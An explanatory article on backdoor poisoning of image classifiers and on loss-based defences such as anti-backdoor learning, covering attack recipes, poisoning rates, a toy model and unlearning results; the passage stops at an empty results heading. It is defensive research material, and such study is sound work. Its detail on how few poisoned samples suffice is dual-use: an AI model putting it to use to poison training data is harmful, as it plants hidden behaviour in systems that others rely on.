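# Finding poisoned training samples by how fast a network fits them

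## What is a backdoored training set, and what can a defender measure?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model works as expected on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by the attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data. They add the trigger to some of the samples and make sure those samples carry the label of a chosen target class. Anyone who trains on the data then builds in the backdoor without knowing it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with a road-sign detector that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when a small sticker was on them.

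Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) reported in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that neural networks tend to fit the altered samples unusually fast, and some defences use that speed to find these samples. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which use an image's pixels to compute a probability for each possible class and then output the most probable one.

### One attack on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, 5,000 to a class. Suppose the attacker picks "airplane" as the target class. They take 5,000 of the 45,000 images in the other classes, stamp a small black-and-white patch in the corner of each, and relabel them "airplane". The poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the whole training set, is 10%. The set now holds 10,000 images labelled "airplane", and half of them are patched images of other things, such as frogs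 and trucks.

A network that trains on this set learns from the clean images what a frog looks like. The poisoned images have little in common except the patch, so the network learns to associate the patch with their label. After training, it classifies a photograph of a frog as a frog, but classifies the same photograph with the patch as an airplane. When Li and colleagues ran an attack of this kind at a 10% poisoning rate, the network assigned every triggered test image to the target class. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 85.43%, against 89.12% for the same kind of network trained on clean data. Only someone who also had the clean-trained network could see this drop. Gu and colleagues found a much smaller drop on handwritten digits, where the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The usual check on held-out images misses the backdoor because none of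 those images contains the trigger.

Many experiments poison 10% of the training set, largely by convention, but attackers can succeed with far fewer samples. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the set, were enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 images to a face-recognition set of about 600,000 and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

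### Poison with correct labels

The attack above is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned samples come from other classes and carry false labels. The false labels are its weak point, because anyone who looks through the "airplane" images and finds a frog has reason to suspect poisoning. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) notes that this mismatch between image and label remains even when the trigger is invisible.

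A clean-label attack avoids the mismatch by altering only images that really show airplanes and leaving their labels unchanged. But just stamping the patch on these images does not work well. Turner and colleagues tried this for each of the ten classes, and even with 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images poisoned, only one class gave a success rate above 50%. The network can already recognise an airplane by its wings, so it does not need to rely on the patch. With a frog labelled "airplane", the patch is the only thing that explains the label. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the patch, using either small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier or a generative model that nudged the image towards another class. With the pixel changes, poisoning 75 images was enough for a success rate above 50% on half the classes.

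According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and reach a lower success rate than attacks that change the labels. The size of the target class also limits how many samples they can poison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, that poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, amounts to only 1% of the dataset. Papers on clean-label attacks therefore often state the poisoning rate as a share of the target class, which is easy to confuse with the share of the whole training set. For example, 6% of one CIFAR-10 class is 0.6% of the training set.

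Seven attacks come up again and again in the experiments on loss-based defences:

- BadNets stamps a fixed patch on the image and changes the label, as in the example above.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint second image or pattern into the whole picture instead of covering a corner.
- Dynamic, also called input-aware or IAB, comes from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*; a second network generates a different trigger for every image, and one image's trigger does not work on another.
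- Trojan starts from a finished network and searches it for a pattern that makes an efficient trigger.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image and uses a slight, smooth warping of it as the trigger.
- SIG is a clean-label attack from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, which lays a weak sinusoidal wave, visible if at all as faint stripes, over images of the target class.
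- The label-consistent attack, CL or CLB for short, is the method of Turner and colleagues: perturb a target-class image so that it is hard to recognise, then add a patch.

### What the attacker and the defender control

Loss-based defences assume an attacker who can change only the training set, not the network, the loss function or the training run. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on a company's data-collection team who could add a few dozen images unnoticed. A company that trains on data from outside suppliers is exposed in the same way.

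The defender controls the training and may, for example, stop early, inspect any intermediate value, drop samples, change labels or start again. They do not know which samples carry the trigger, how many do, or whether any do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, also do without a separate set of images known to be clean, which many other defences require. A defence that always discards something will discard good data if nobody has attacked the dataset. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss what their defence does in that case, which deserves more attention.

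Several standard attacks were first designed for an attacker who controls training as well as the data. The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network and hands it to a customer, and Nguyen and Tran gave the attacker full control of training for both Dynamic and WaNet. To test a defence against Dynamic as a pure data attack, Li and colleagues used the original trigger generator to produce a fixed poisoned dataset, then trained a fresh network on it. A defence that does well in that setting has therefore been tested against a weaker attacker than the original one. WaNet also trains on warped images with correct labels, a kind of cover sample that matters later for defences that rely on fast fitting.

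### The loss of a single sample

The defender's main instrument is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's current answer fits a sample's label. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. If the network gives probability *p* to the label that the dataset attaches to the sample, then

loss = −ln *p*

A poisoned image might show a frog with a patch and have the label "airplane". Before the network has learned the patch, it might give "airplane" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91. Once it has learned the patch, it might give "airplane" a probability of 0.98, and the loss falls to about 0.02. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes gives each label a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 2.30.

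The formula uses the label in the dataset, whether or not it is correct. A defender can therefore compute the loss without knowing the correct label, but can't tell from a low loss alone that a sample is poisoned, since an easy, unpoisoned picture of an airplane may also have a loss of 0.02.

A sample's loss also depends on which network computes it. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute losses on a training set with 100 dirty-label poisoned samples among 50,000. The classifier had never seen the patch, so it gave the poisoned samples high losses, as it would other mislabelled images. About 20 of the 300 samples with the highest loss were poisoned, or roughly 7%, compared with 0.2% of the whole set. A network trained on the poisoned set ends up giving the same kind of sample a very low loss.

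Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. At each step, the computer calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. Each step uses a small random batch of samples, and the ones the network currently gets wrong affect the update most. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With batches of 50, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 1,000 steps, and a typical run lasts around 100 epochs. A defender who records every sample's loss at the end of each epoch has 50,000 loss curves to compare, one per sample.

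### Scoring an attack and a defence

Two numbers describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that it assigns to the target class:

ASR = Pr[ model(*x* with trigger) = target | true class of *x* ≠ target ]

The condition on the right excludes airplanes, since even a model without a backdoor would normally classify a patched airplane as an airplane. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class, so the ASR in the running example is computed over 9,000 of them. A defence needs both a low ASR and high clean accuracy, because a model that has lost everything it learned may also have an ASR near zero. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of more than a million images, several reduced clean accuracy to almost zero.

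Other numbers describe how well a defence sorts the training samples. Isolation precision is the share of flagged samples that are truly poisoned. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that the defence flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Some invented figures for a set of 50,000 show how far these can come apart:

| Poisoned samples in the set | Samples flagged | Poisoned among the flagged | Isolation precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
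|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 450 | 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 100% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 100% | 0.9% |

The defence in the top row is rarely wrong about what it flags, but it leaves 4,550 poisoned samples in place. The defence in the bottom row finds every poisoned sample, but its precision is low because it flags ten times as many samples as the attacker poisoned. On a set with no poison, precision is zero whatever the defence flags, and only the false positive rate is informative.

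In practice, a defender can compute few of these measures. The ASR requires the trigger, and the sorting figures require a list of the poisoned samples. Researchers have both because they planted the poison themselves. A defender can record the loss curves and, with some trustworthy test images, measure the clean accuracy.

### Removing poison during training, or repairing the model afterwards

Abad and colleagues found that 33% of published defences act during training and nearly 60% act on a finished model. Someone repairing a finished model usually has the model and perhaps a small clean dataset, but not the poisoned samples, so they have to infer from the model what the trigger might be or which parameters respond to it. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class, and treats an abnormally small one as evidence of a backdoor.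 Li and colleagues used it with 500 clean images to reconstruct the BadNets trigger, then trained the model to forget that trigger, which cut the ASR from 100% to 0.12% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the search assumes that one pattern works on all images, and Nguyen and Tran designed the Dynamic attack so that no such pattern exists.

A defender who acts during training can measure the loss on every sample, including the poisoned ones, and does not have to reconstruct anything. Low loss helps identify poisoned samples only briefly, because as training continues the network fits many clean samples closely too. In experiments by Li and colleagues, low loss had become a poor guide to poison after about 20 epochs.

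Acting early brings two difficulties. First, the defender has to find nearly all the poisoned samples. If they delete 4,900 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the running example, 100 remain, and 75 were enough for the patch attack in tests by Turner and colleagues. Second, poisoned samples show a low loss only once the network has begun to learn the trigger. By the time the defender can identify them, the network already has the backdoor, so the defender must either make it unlearn the backdoor or discard it and train another.

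## Why does a network fit poisoned samples faster than clean ones?

The main evidence that networks fit poisoned samples faster is a set of loss curves that Li and colleagues plotted for nine attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they poisoned 10% of the training set, trained a small 16-layer network (WideResNet-16-1) in the ordinary way, and tracked the average loss on the poisoned and clean images separately. The attacks were BadNets, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic, SIG, CL, and three that target the network's internal representation of an image: feature collision (FC), the Deep Feature Space Trojan (DFST) and the Latent Backdoor Attack (LBA).

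For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean samples over the first few epochs. For six of them it was almost zero after two epochs, while SIG, FC and LBA took longer. Li and colleagues also ran BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at each higher rate.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested for the effect on a different network, PreAct-ResNet18, using the BadNets, Blend and SIG attacks. They found it in most cases, but with BadNets the loss on poisoned samples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, even though the finished backdoor worked well. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering training images, for example by cropping them, which may spoil a small trigger patch. Li and colleagues had switched augmentation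 off when they ran the attacks because it weakens backdoors, so their loss curves come from conditions that favour the trigger.

### Are stronger attacks easier to catch?

Li and colleagues also concluded from the curves that the network fits a stronger attack's samples faster, which makes them easier to detect. They argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, since otherwise the attack would fail or need many more poisoned samples. If they are right, attackers cannot build a powerful backdoor without the loss on its samples falling quickly.

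The nine attacks support this only weakly. The three slow ones had the lowest success rates, at 88.52% for FC, 99.13% for LBA and 99.46% for SIG. But DFST, which the network fitted within two epochs, was at 99.76%, and its lead of 0.3 percentage points over SIG is too small to show much. Only FC was clearly weaker than the rest. BadNets succeeded almost every time at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, yet the network fitted it at a different speed at each rate. The success rate is measured at the end of training, and 100 epochs leave plenty of time to learn a slow trigger.

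The claim is better supported when "stronger" means more poisoned samples or a more pronounced trigger within the same attack. Wu and colleagues found that both made the loss on poisoned samples fall faster. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor, and reports that the branch captured it sooner at higher poisoning rates. It also reports that what the network learns from weak attacks is harder to distinguish from clean material that is easy to learn. An attacker who knows this can use fewer poisoned samples or a fainter trigger, though the backdoor may then be somewhat less reliable.

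### Gradients that add up

The usual explanation is that poisoned samples reinforce one another during training. In the CIFAR-10 example with 10% poisoning, a batch of 50 images contains about five with the patch. They may show a frog, two trucks, a cat and a ship, but all five have the same patch and the label "airplane". Each training step updates the network using the average gradient over the batch. The part of each poisoned image's gradient that ties the patch to "airplane" points in nearly the same direction, so these parts add up. The parts that would tie frog-like or truck-like pixels to "airplane" have little in common, and correctly labelled frogs and trucks in the same batch counteract them. The next batch also contains patched images, which push the network in the same direction again.

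Five clean frog images give a much less consistent signal. They differ in pose, colour and background, so a weight change that helps the network fit one may do little for another. The network first has to learn features that respond to frogs in general, which takes many more steps.

Wu and colleagues measured gradients during training under the Blend attack. For each network parameter, they divided the squared mean of the gradient across samples by its variance. This ratio is high when the samples push the parameter in the same direction. It was much larger for poisoned samples than for clean ones, especially in early epochs. Poisoned samples also had larger gradients. Both differences remained at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but there were too few poisoned samples to dominate the updates.

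Wu and colleagues attribute the agreement to the shared target label. That can't be the whole explanation, because clean airplanes share a label too. Their comparison pools clean images from all ten classes, so it doesn't separate the effect of a shared label from the effect of a shared trigger. Comparing poisoned samples with clean samples from a single class would separate the two effects.

If building features for natural objects is the slow part, the poisoned samples should lose their lead when the network already has those features. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) includes such a test, in which a classifier is trained with poisoned data on top of an encoder, a network that has already learned on clean data to turn images into features. The loss on BadNets samples fell about as fast as the loss on clean samples, and the loss on Blend samples fell more slowly. When the whole network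 was trained from scratch, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster than the clean loss, as usual. This result fits the explanation, but another possible cause is that the encoder barely responds to a trigger it wasn't trained on. Either way, low loss is a much less useful sign of poisoning for a defender who starts from a pretrained encoder.

### A toy model of the first step

A simplified model with two weights illustrates, for the first gradient step only, how trigger size and poisoning rate combine. There are two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and the attacker's target is +1. Every sample has a natural feature of size *m* whose sign matches its true class. The attacker takes a fraction *r* of the whole set, all from class −1, adds a trigger feature of size *a* to each sample, and changes the labels to +1.

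| Samples | Share of the set | Natural feature | Trigger feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class +1 | 1/2 | +*m* | 0 | +1 |
| Clean, class −1 | 1/2 − *r* | −*m* | 0 | −1 |
| Poisoned | *r* | −*m* | *a* | +1 |

The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A sample's margin is its score times its label, so a positive margin means the model predicts that label. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the two-class form of cross-entropy, and it falls as the margin grows. Both weights start at zero, so every sample starts with the same loss, ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

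At that point each sample pushes each weight by half its label times its feature value. Averaging over the set and taking a step of size *η* gives

natural weight = (*η*/2) · (1 − 2*r*)*m*

trigger weight = (*η*/2) · *r* *a*

The natural weight has the factor 1 − 2*r* because the poisoned samples carry the wrong label and cancel part of the clean signal. The margins after the step are

clean margin = (*η*/2) · (1 − 2*r*)*m*²

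poisoned margin = (*η*/2) · [*r* *a*² − (1 − 2*r*)*m*²]

The trigger size appears squared because a larger trigger pushes its weight harder and then also gets more out of that weight when the model computes the score. The minus sign is there because a poisoned sample's natural feature still points to its true class. Poisoned samples gain more margin than clean ones when

*r* *a*² > 2(1 − 2*r*)*m*²

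With *r* = 0.10 and *m* = 1, the poisoned margin exceeds the clean margin only when the trigger size *a* is greater than 4. At *a* = 5, the poisoned margin is 1.7 and the clean margin is 0.8, in units of *η*/2. At *a* = 3, the poisoned margin is only 0.1, well below the clean margin.

The toy model needs a trigger as large as four times the natural feature because it gives every sample the same natural feature, which makes clean data unrealistically easy to fit. Suppose instead there are 16 natural features, each present in a sixteenth of the samples. Each natural weight then gets a sixteenth of the push, the clean margin shrinks by the same factor, and *a* only has to exceed 1. The network can fit poisoned samples as fast as clean ones even when the trigger is no stronger than any one natural feature, because the trigger is the same in every poisoned sample.

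### What theory proves and what is only observed

A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class. Grass behind cows is a common example, and a trigger is a shortcut that somebody has planted. A good deal of evidence indicates that networks pick up such features early. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) summarises earlier work in which gradient descent learned functions of increasing complexity, a tendency known as simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites an experiment in which filtering some spatial frequencies out of the training images badly damaged test performance, a sign that the network had relied on surface statistics.

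Proofs exist for simpler systems. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the real one if the spurious feature is strong and common enough. The proof assumes simplified data and a network whose internal features hardly change during training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) assumes nothing about the data's structure, but it requires small weights and does not specify which features the network learns.

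A trigger may also be too rare for some of this theory to apply. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) assumes that a network behaves much like a linear model early in training, but extends this only to spurious features that appear in most of a class's examples. In the CIFAR-10 example, 10% poisoning puts the patch on half of the images labelled "airplane". At 1%, it is on 500 of 5,500 such images, or about 9%.

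The closest theory to the backdoor case is in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), which solves a small model exactly. In the linear version, the trigger's contribution to the margin grows with the poisoned fraction times the square of the trigger strength, matching *r* *a*² in the toy model. An attacker who poisons 100 times fewer samples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. When the model also has a feature that can align with the trigger, the contribution grows with the fourth power of the strength, so a trigger about three times as strong is enough. On data modelled on handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with such a feature and 15% without it.

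However, these formulas describe the model after training reaches its optimum and do not give how fast it gets there. For their main result, Seddik and Seddik also fix the adaptable feature in the trigger's direction, although they report that gradient descent finds a direction fairly close to it.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) found that a classifier has to make its decision function considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that strong enough regularisation, which penalises complexity, can prevent this while keeping accuracy on clean samples high. This is compatible with the trigger itself being easy to learn, because a patch is a simple feature even though "frogs are frogs unless they have a patch" is a more complicated rule than "frogs are frogs". None of these results proves that a deep image classifier will fit triggered frogs before clean ones, and the support for that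 remains experimental.

### When low loss meant a correct label

Before Li and colleagues used low loss to find poisoned samples, researchers who dealt with mislabelled data usually used it to find samples that were probably correct. These small-loss methods work because a network tends to fit correctly labelled samples before mislabelled ones. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, built a general procedure on this that trains briefly, keeps a fixed share of the samples, chosen for lowest loss, retrains on those alone, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels systematically wrong, it raised accuracy from 62.03% to 81.01%, compared with 90.14% for training on only the correctly labelled samples. Their proofs cover generalised linear models with corrupted outputs, not deep networks or triggers.

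The toy model gives the same result when there is no trigger. With *a* = 0, a mislabelled sample's margin after the first step is negative, so its loss rises while the clean loss falls. Ordinary mislabelled samples share no feature that could offset the wrong label.

Shen and Sanghavi also tried a backdoor attack. They put an L-shaped or X-shaped mark on 250 images, 0.5% of the training set, and labeled those images as the target class. The network fitted the clean samples first, the opposite of what Li and colleagues later found. Discarding the 2% of samples with the highest loss over several rounds cut the attack success rate from 96–98% to at most 1.3%.

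The poisoning rate seems a more likely cause of the difference than the type of attack. It was 20 times higher in Li and colleagues' experiment than in Shen and Sanghavi's, and the toy model also supports this explanation. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of attack, since Shen and Sanghavi tested only simple patches of the BadNets kind. But Li and colleagues' nine attacks included BadNets too, and the network fitted the BadNets samples within two epochs. A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate, so can't be sure whether to suspect the samples with the lowest loss or those with the highest.

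### Why raw loss is a poor filter

Even where the network fits poisoned samples first, Li and colleagues found that removing low-loss samples early in training does not work well. Their curves show average loss, which can hide poisoned samples that the network fits slowly. If 4,900 poisoned images have a loss of 0.02 and another 100 have a loss of 4, the average is only about 0.1. A filter would miss those 100, which can be enough for the Trojan or Dynamic attack to succeed.

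Training long enough to fit the slower poisoned samples also gives the losses on clean samples time to fall. After 20 epochs of ordinary training under the BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, compared with about 10% in a random pick. The figure was 21% on a subset of ImageNet but 89% on a set of traffic signs, so it depends heavily on the data. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) found that most low-loss samples were poisoned under the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, but some clean samples had equally low losses, and no fixed threshold could separate the two groups precisely.

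Li and colleagues tried to keep poisoned and clean samples apart for longer with local gradient ascent, which changes the loss function so that the loss on clean samples doesn't fall as far as it normally would.

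## How does anti-backdoor learning isolate and unlearn poisoned samples?

Local gradient ascent is the opening stage of anti-backdoor learning (ABL), the defence that Li and colleagues built on their loss curves. A defender who had a list of the poisoned samples could train the network to do well on the clean samples and badly on the poisoned ones, by minimising

average loss on clean samples − average loss on poisoned samples

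The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the poisoned samples. The defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so ABL first uses the training loss to find a small set that very likely are, then uses that set to make the network unlearn the backdoor.

### Holding the clean loss near 0.5

For the first 20 epochs, ABL replaces each sample's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − *γ*) · ℓ, where *γ* = 0.5

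The modified loss equals the ordinary loss when that loss is above 0.5, and its negative when it is below. Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.45 on a clean frog image. The ordinary loss is 0.8, so the modified loss is also 0.8 and training lowers it as usual. On another frog image, the probability is 0.74, so the ordinary loss is 0.3 and the modified loss is −0.3. A training step that lowers the modified loss to −0.4 raises the ordinary loss to 0.4. The ordinary loss on clean samples therefore tends to settle around 0.5, where the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.61.

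The same rule applies to poisoned samples, yet their loss doesn't settle at 0.5. Li and colleagues' explanation is that it falls too fast for the threshold to hold it. The cross-entropy gradient suggests a more specific reason. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) give the size of its push on the labelled class's score as 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that label. The push is 0.26 at a loss of 0.3 but only 0.02 at a loss of 0.02, so a clean sample that drifts just below the threshold gets a firm push back up, while a poisoned sample whose loss drops almost to zero within an epoch or two gets hardly any.

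Local gradient ascent resembles an older technique called flooding. To stop networks from becoming overconfident on their training data, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replaced the loss *L* with |*L* − *b*| + *b*, where *b* is a chosen "flood level". The gradient is unchanged when the loss is above *b* and reverses when it is below, as in local gradient ascent. Flooding applies this rule to the average loss of a batch, whereas Li and colleagues' formula applies it to each sample.

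The separation between the two groups' losses is easier to see with flooding. Suppose a batch of 50 contains five patched images with a loss of 0.02 and 45 clean images with a loss of 0.55. The average is 0.497, slightly below a flood level of 0.5, so the next step raises the loss on the whole batch. It pushes about 20 times as hard on each clean image as on each patched one. The average loss therefore stays near 0.5 while the loss on the patched images stays near zero.

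Li and colleagues tried replacing local gradient ascent in ABL with flooding at a level of 0.5. Flooding worked about as well against BadNets, Trojan, Blend and Dynamic, though local gradient ascent did slightly better on Blend and Dynamic. BackdoorBench's *defense.abl*, a public implementation of ABL, offers both methods as settings. The exact formula seems to matter less than keeping the loss on clean samples from falling. Li and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which softens the training labels to make networks less confident, and isolated the samples with the most confident predictions. This version did far worse against Trojan, Blend and Dynamic.

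### Taking the lowest 1%

At the end of epoch 20, ABL ranks all training samples by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. Under the BadNets attack, Li and colleagues found that only 26% of the isolated images were poisoned with ordinary training, but all 500 were poisoned with local gradient ascent. The isolated images were also all poisoned on their traffic-sign and ImageNet data, and this remained true when they raised *γ* to 1.0 or 1.5. The higher values widened the gap between the poisoned and clean losses, but training became noticeably less stable at 1.5.

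Those precision figures are for BadNets, one of the easiest attacks to isolate. Li and colleagues also compared ABL with activation clustering and spectral signatures, two methods that search for poisoned samples in the network's internal representations. ABL had the highest precision on all six attacks tested. These two methods did well against BadNets and Trojan but poorly against the other four.

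ABL can be this precise because only the bottom 500 places in the ranking have to be right. Thousands of other poisoned images can be mixed in with clean ones further up without lowering its precision. The drawback is a true positive rate of only 10%. In the running example, 4,500 of the 5,000 patched images stay among the 49,500 that ABL treats as clean, so 9.1% of that group is poisoned, hardly less than the original 10%.

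The timing of isolation was fairly flexible. Li and colleagues tried isolating samples after 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs, and the final attack success rate for BadNets ranged only from 1.12% to 4.05%. The Dynamic attack was more sensitive to timing, with a success rate of 25.33% when isolation came after 10 epochs and 18.46% after 20.

### Unlearning a finished backdoor

Once it has the isolated set, ABL minimises

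average loss on the remaining samples − average loss on the isolated samples

This is the objective from the start of the section, with the best available guess replacing the true lists. Li and colleagues call the second half global gradient ascent because no threshold limits how far the loss can rise.

On paper, this stage follows directly after epoch 20. The schedule in the experiments had another long phase in between:

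| Epochs | What the network trains on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | All samples, with local gradient ascent, at a learning rate of 0.1 | Separate the losses, then isolate 1% |
| 21–80 | The full training set, with data augmentation | Recover clean accuracy |
| 81–100 | The unlearning objective, at a learning rate of 0.0001 | Remove the backdoor |

Holding the clean loss at 0.5 leaves the network undertrained, which is why it needs the 60 middle epochs. Those epochs also include the poisoned samples, so the network enters the last stage with a fully working backdoor, which ABL then makes it unlearn.

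Unlearning suppresses the backdoor quickly. Li and colleagues published the log of a BadNets run with their code, under slightly different settings. Before unlearning, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was 93.24%. One epoch of unlearning cut the success rate to 15.84%, and a second cut it to 0.30%. After four epochs, clean accuracy was 91.80%. In their conference slides, they say unlearning needs 10 to 20 epochs.

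The low learning rate is a sensible precaution because the objective has no minimum. The loss on the remaining samples can't go below zero, but the loss on the isolated samples can rise without limit. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), who studied the same kind of objective in text classifiers in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, point out that gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point. The gradient from the isolated samples is also weakest at the beginning, when the network gives the target label a probability close to 1, and grows as that probability falls. In a demonstration on Li and colleagues' code page, the average loss on triggered test images rose from 0.0007 to 4.2 after one epoch, 15.4 after two and 30.4 after five. The defender has to decide when to stop, and clean accuracy on trusted images is the only direct guide.

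### Why 500 images can outweigh 4,500

It may seem odd that unlearning 500 patched images works while 4,500 others still teach the network that the patch means "airplane". Part of the answer is that the objective weights the two groups very differently. The isolated images make up the whole of one average, while the remaining patched images make up only 9.1% of the other. If all patched images have the same loss ℓ, they contribute

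0.09ℓ − ℓ = −0.91ℓ

to the objective, so training lowers the objective by raising ℓ. Each isolated image counts 99 times as much as each image in the remainder.

The losses on the patched images tend to rise and fall together because the network fits all of them through the same shortcut. Li and colleagues describe the link between the trigger and a single target class as the second weakness of backdoor attacks, after fast fitting. The network has to lose only this one association, rather than forget 5,000 separate facts, and any 500 images that depend on the association can be used to weaken it.

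Work on a much larger model supports the idea that a small sample is enough. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues planted backdoors in CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, by poisoning 3% of the data used to adapt it to a classification task. They then trained the backdoored model a little further on 2,000 triggered images, recorded how its weights changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the backdoored weights. This cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 2% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet on three datasets, and the models kept at least about 95% of their clean accuracy. The backdoor evidently occupied a direction in the weights that could be removed with little other damage. However, the defender knew the trigger, and a network trained from scratch may not separate the backdoor from what else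 it has learned so neatly. Abdelraheem and colleagues also cite earlier work in which gradient ascent fell short at removing backdoors from smaller models.

### Relabelling and retraining

A simpler defence would be to correct the labels of the isolated images, or to discard them and train again. Li and colleagues tested several such options against BadNets with a 10% poisoning rate, using ABL's isolation step each time. Clean accuracy without a defence was 85.43%.

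| What to do with the isolated images | ASR, 1% isolated | ASR, 20% isolated | Clean accuracy, 20% isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle their labels among themselves | 99.98% | 30.23% | 83.76% |
| Give each a random label | 99.92% | 75.12% | 83.47% |
| Relabel them with a network trained on the rest | 100% | 21.26% | 84.38% |
| Discard them and fine-tune the whole network on the rest | 100% | 99.12% | 83.64% |
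| Discard them and retrain from scratch on the rest | 100% | 11.21% | 86.02% |

All of these fail at 1% isolation, where ABL reached 3.04%. Retraining from scratch on the remaining 49,500 images repeats the BadNets attack with a poisoning rate of 9.1%. Randomizing labels affects only the 500 isolated images, and the other 4,500 patched images are still labeled "airplane", so that remains by far the best prediction for an image with the patch. The network that relabels the isolated images was itself trained on 4,500 patched ones and has the backdoor, so it labels the patched frogs as airplanes again. Shuffling may change nothing, because if every isolated image is poisoned, all 500 already have the label "airplane".

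At 20% isolation, the defender flags 10,000 images, enough to include all 5,000 poisoned ones. Retraining on the remaining images works well, though an attack success rate of 11.21% suggests that some of them still contain the patch. Fine-tuning the existing network on the same images barely helps, leaving the rate at 99.12%. Clean images don't contain the patch, so training on them does little to weaken the network's learned association with it. This is the strongest argument for an explicit unlearning step when a defender wants to keep the trained network.

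These tests don't show how much gradient ascent itself helps. The relabelled images went back into the training set with the same weight as the other images, while ABL gives each isolated image 99 times the weight of the others. Li and colleagues don't report giving the relabelled images that extra weight, which might have done much better than 99.92%.

### How much to isolate

The comparison at 20% isolation favours ABL in another way. ABL's attack success rate of 3.04% and clean accuracy of 86.11% there are identical to its results at 1% isolation, so Li and colleagues appear to have compared each method at its best setting. That is a fair way to choose between complete methods, but ABL would probably do worse if it had to isolate 20% of the training samples.

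When Li and colleagues varied ABL's isolation rate from 1% to 20%, higher rates lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. With 5,000 poisoned images in the set, at least half of any 10,000 isolated images are clean, and ABL then trains the network to misclassify them. These are the clean images with the lowest loss, so they are likely to be the most typical examples of their classes. Unlearning them damages what the network has learned about them, whereas a network retrained without them can learn the same features from other images.

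Li and colleagues found that isolation rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks they tried, and they settled on 1%. This choice assumes that the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know, is well above 1%.

Unlearning can reduce accuracy somewhat even when every isolated image is poisoned. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* argues that poisoned images still contain useful features, such as the frog behind the patch, and that the network may lose some of these when it unlearns the whole image. The paper also objects that ABL splits the dataset only once, so a poisoned image that ends up in the clean group stays there for the rest of training.

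### Results against ten attacks

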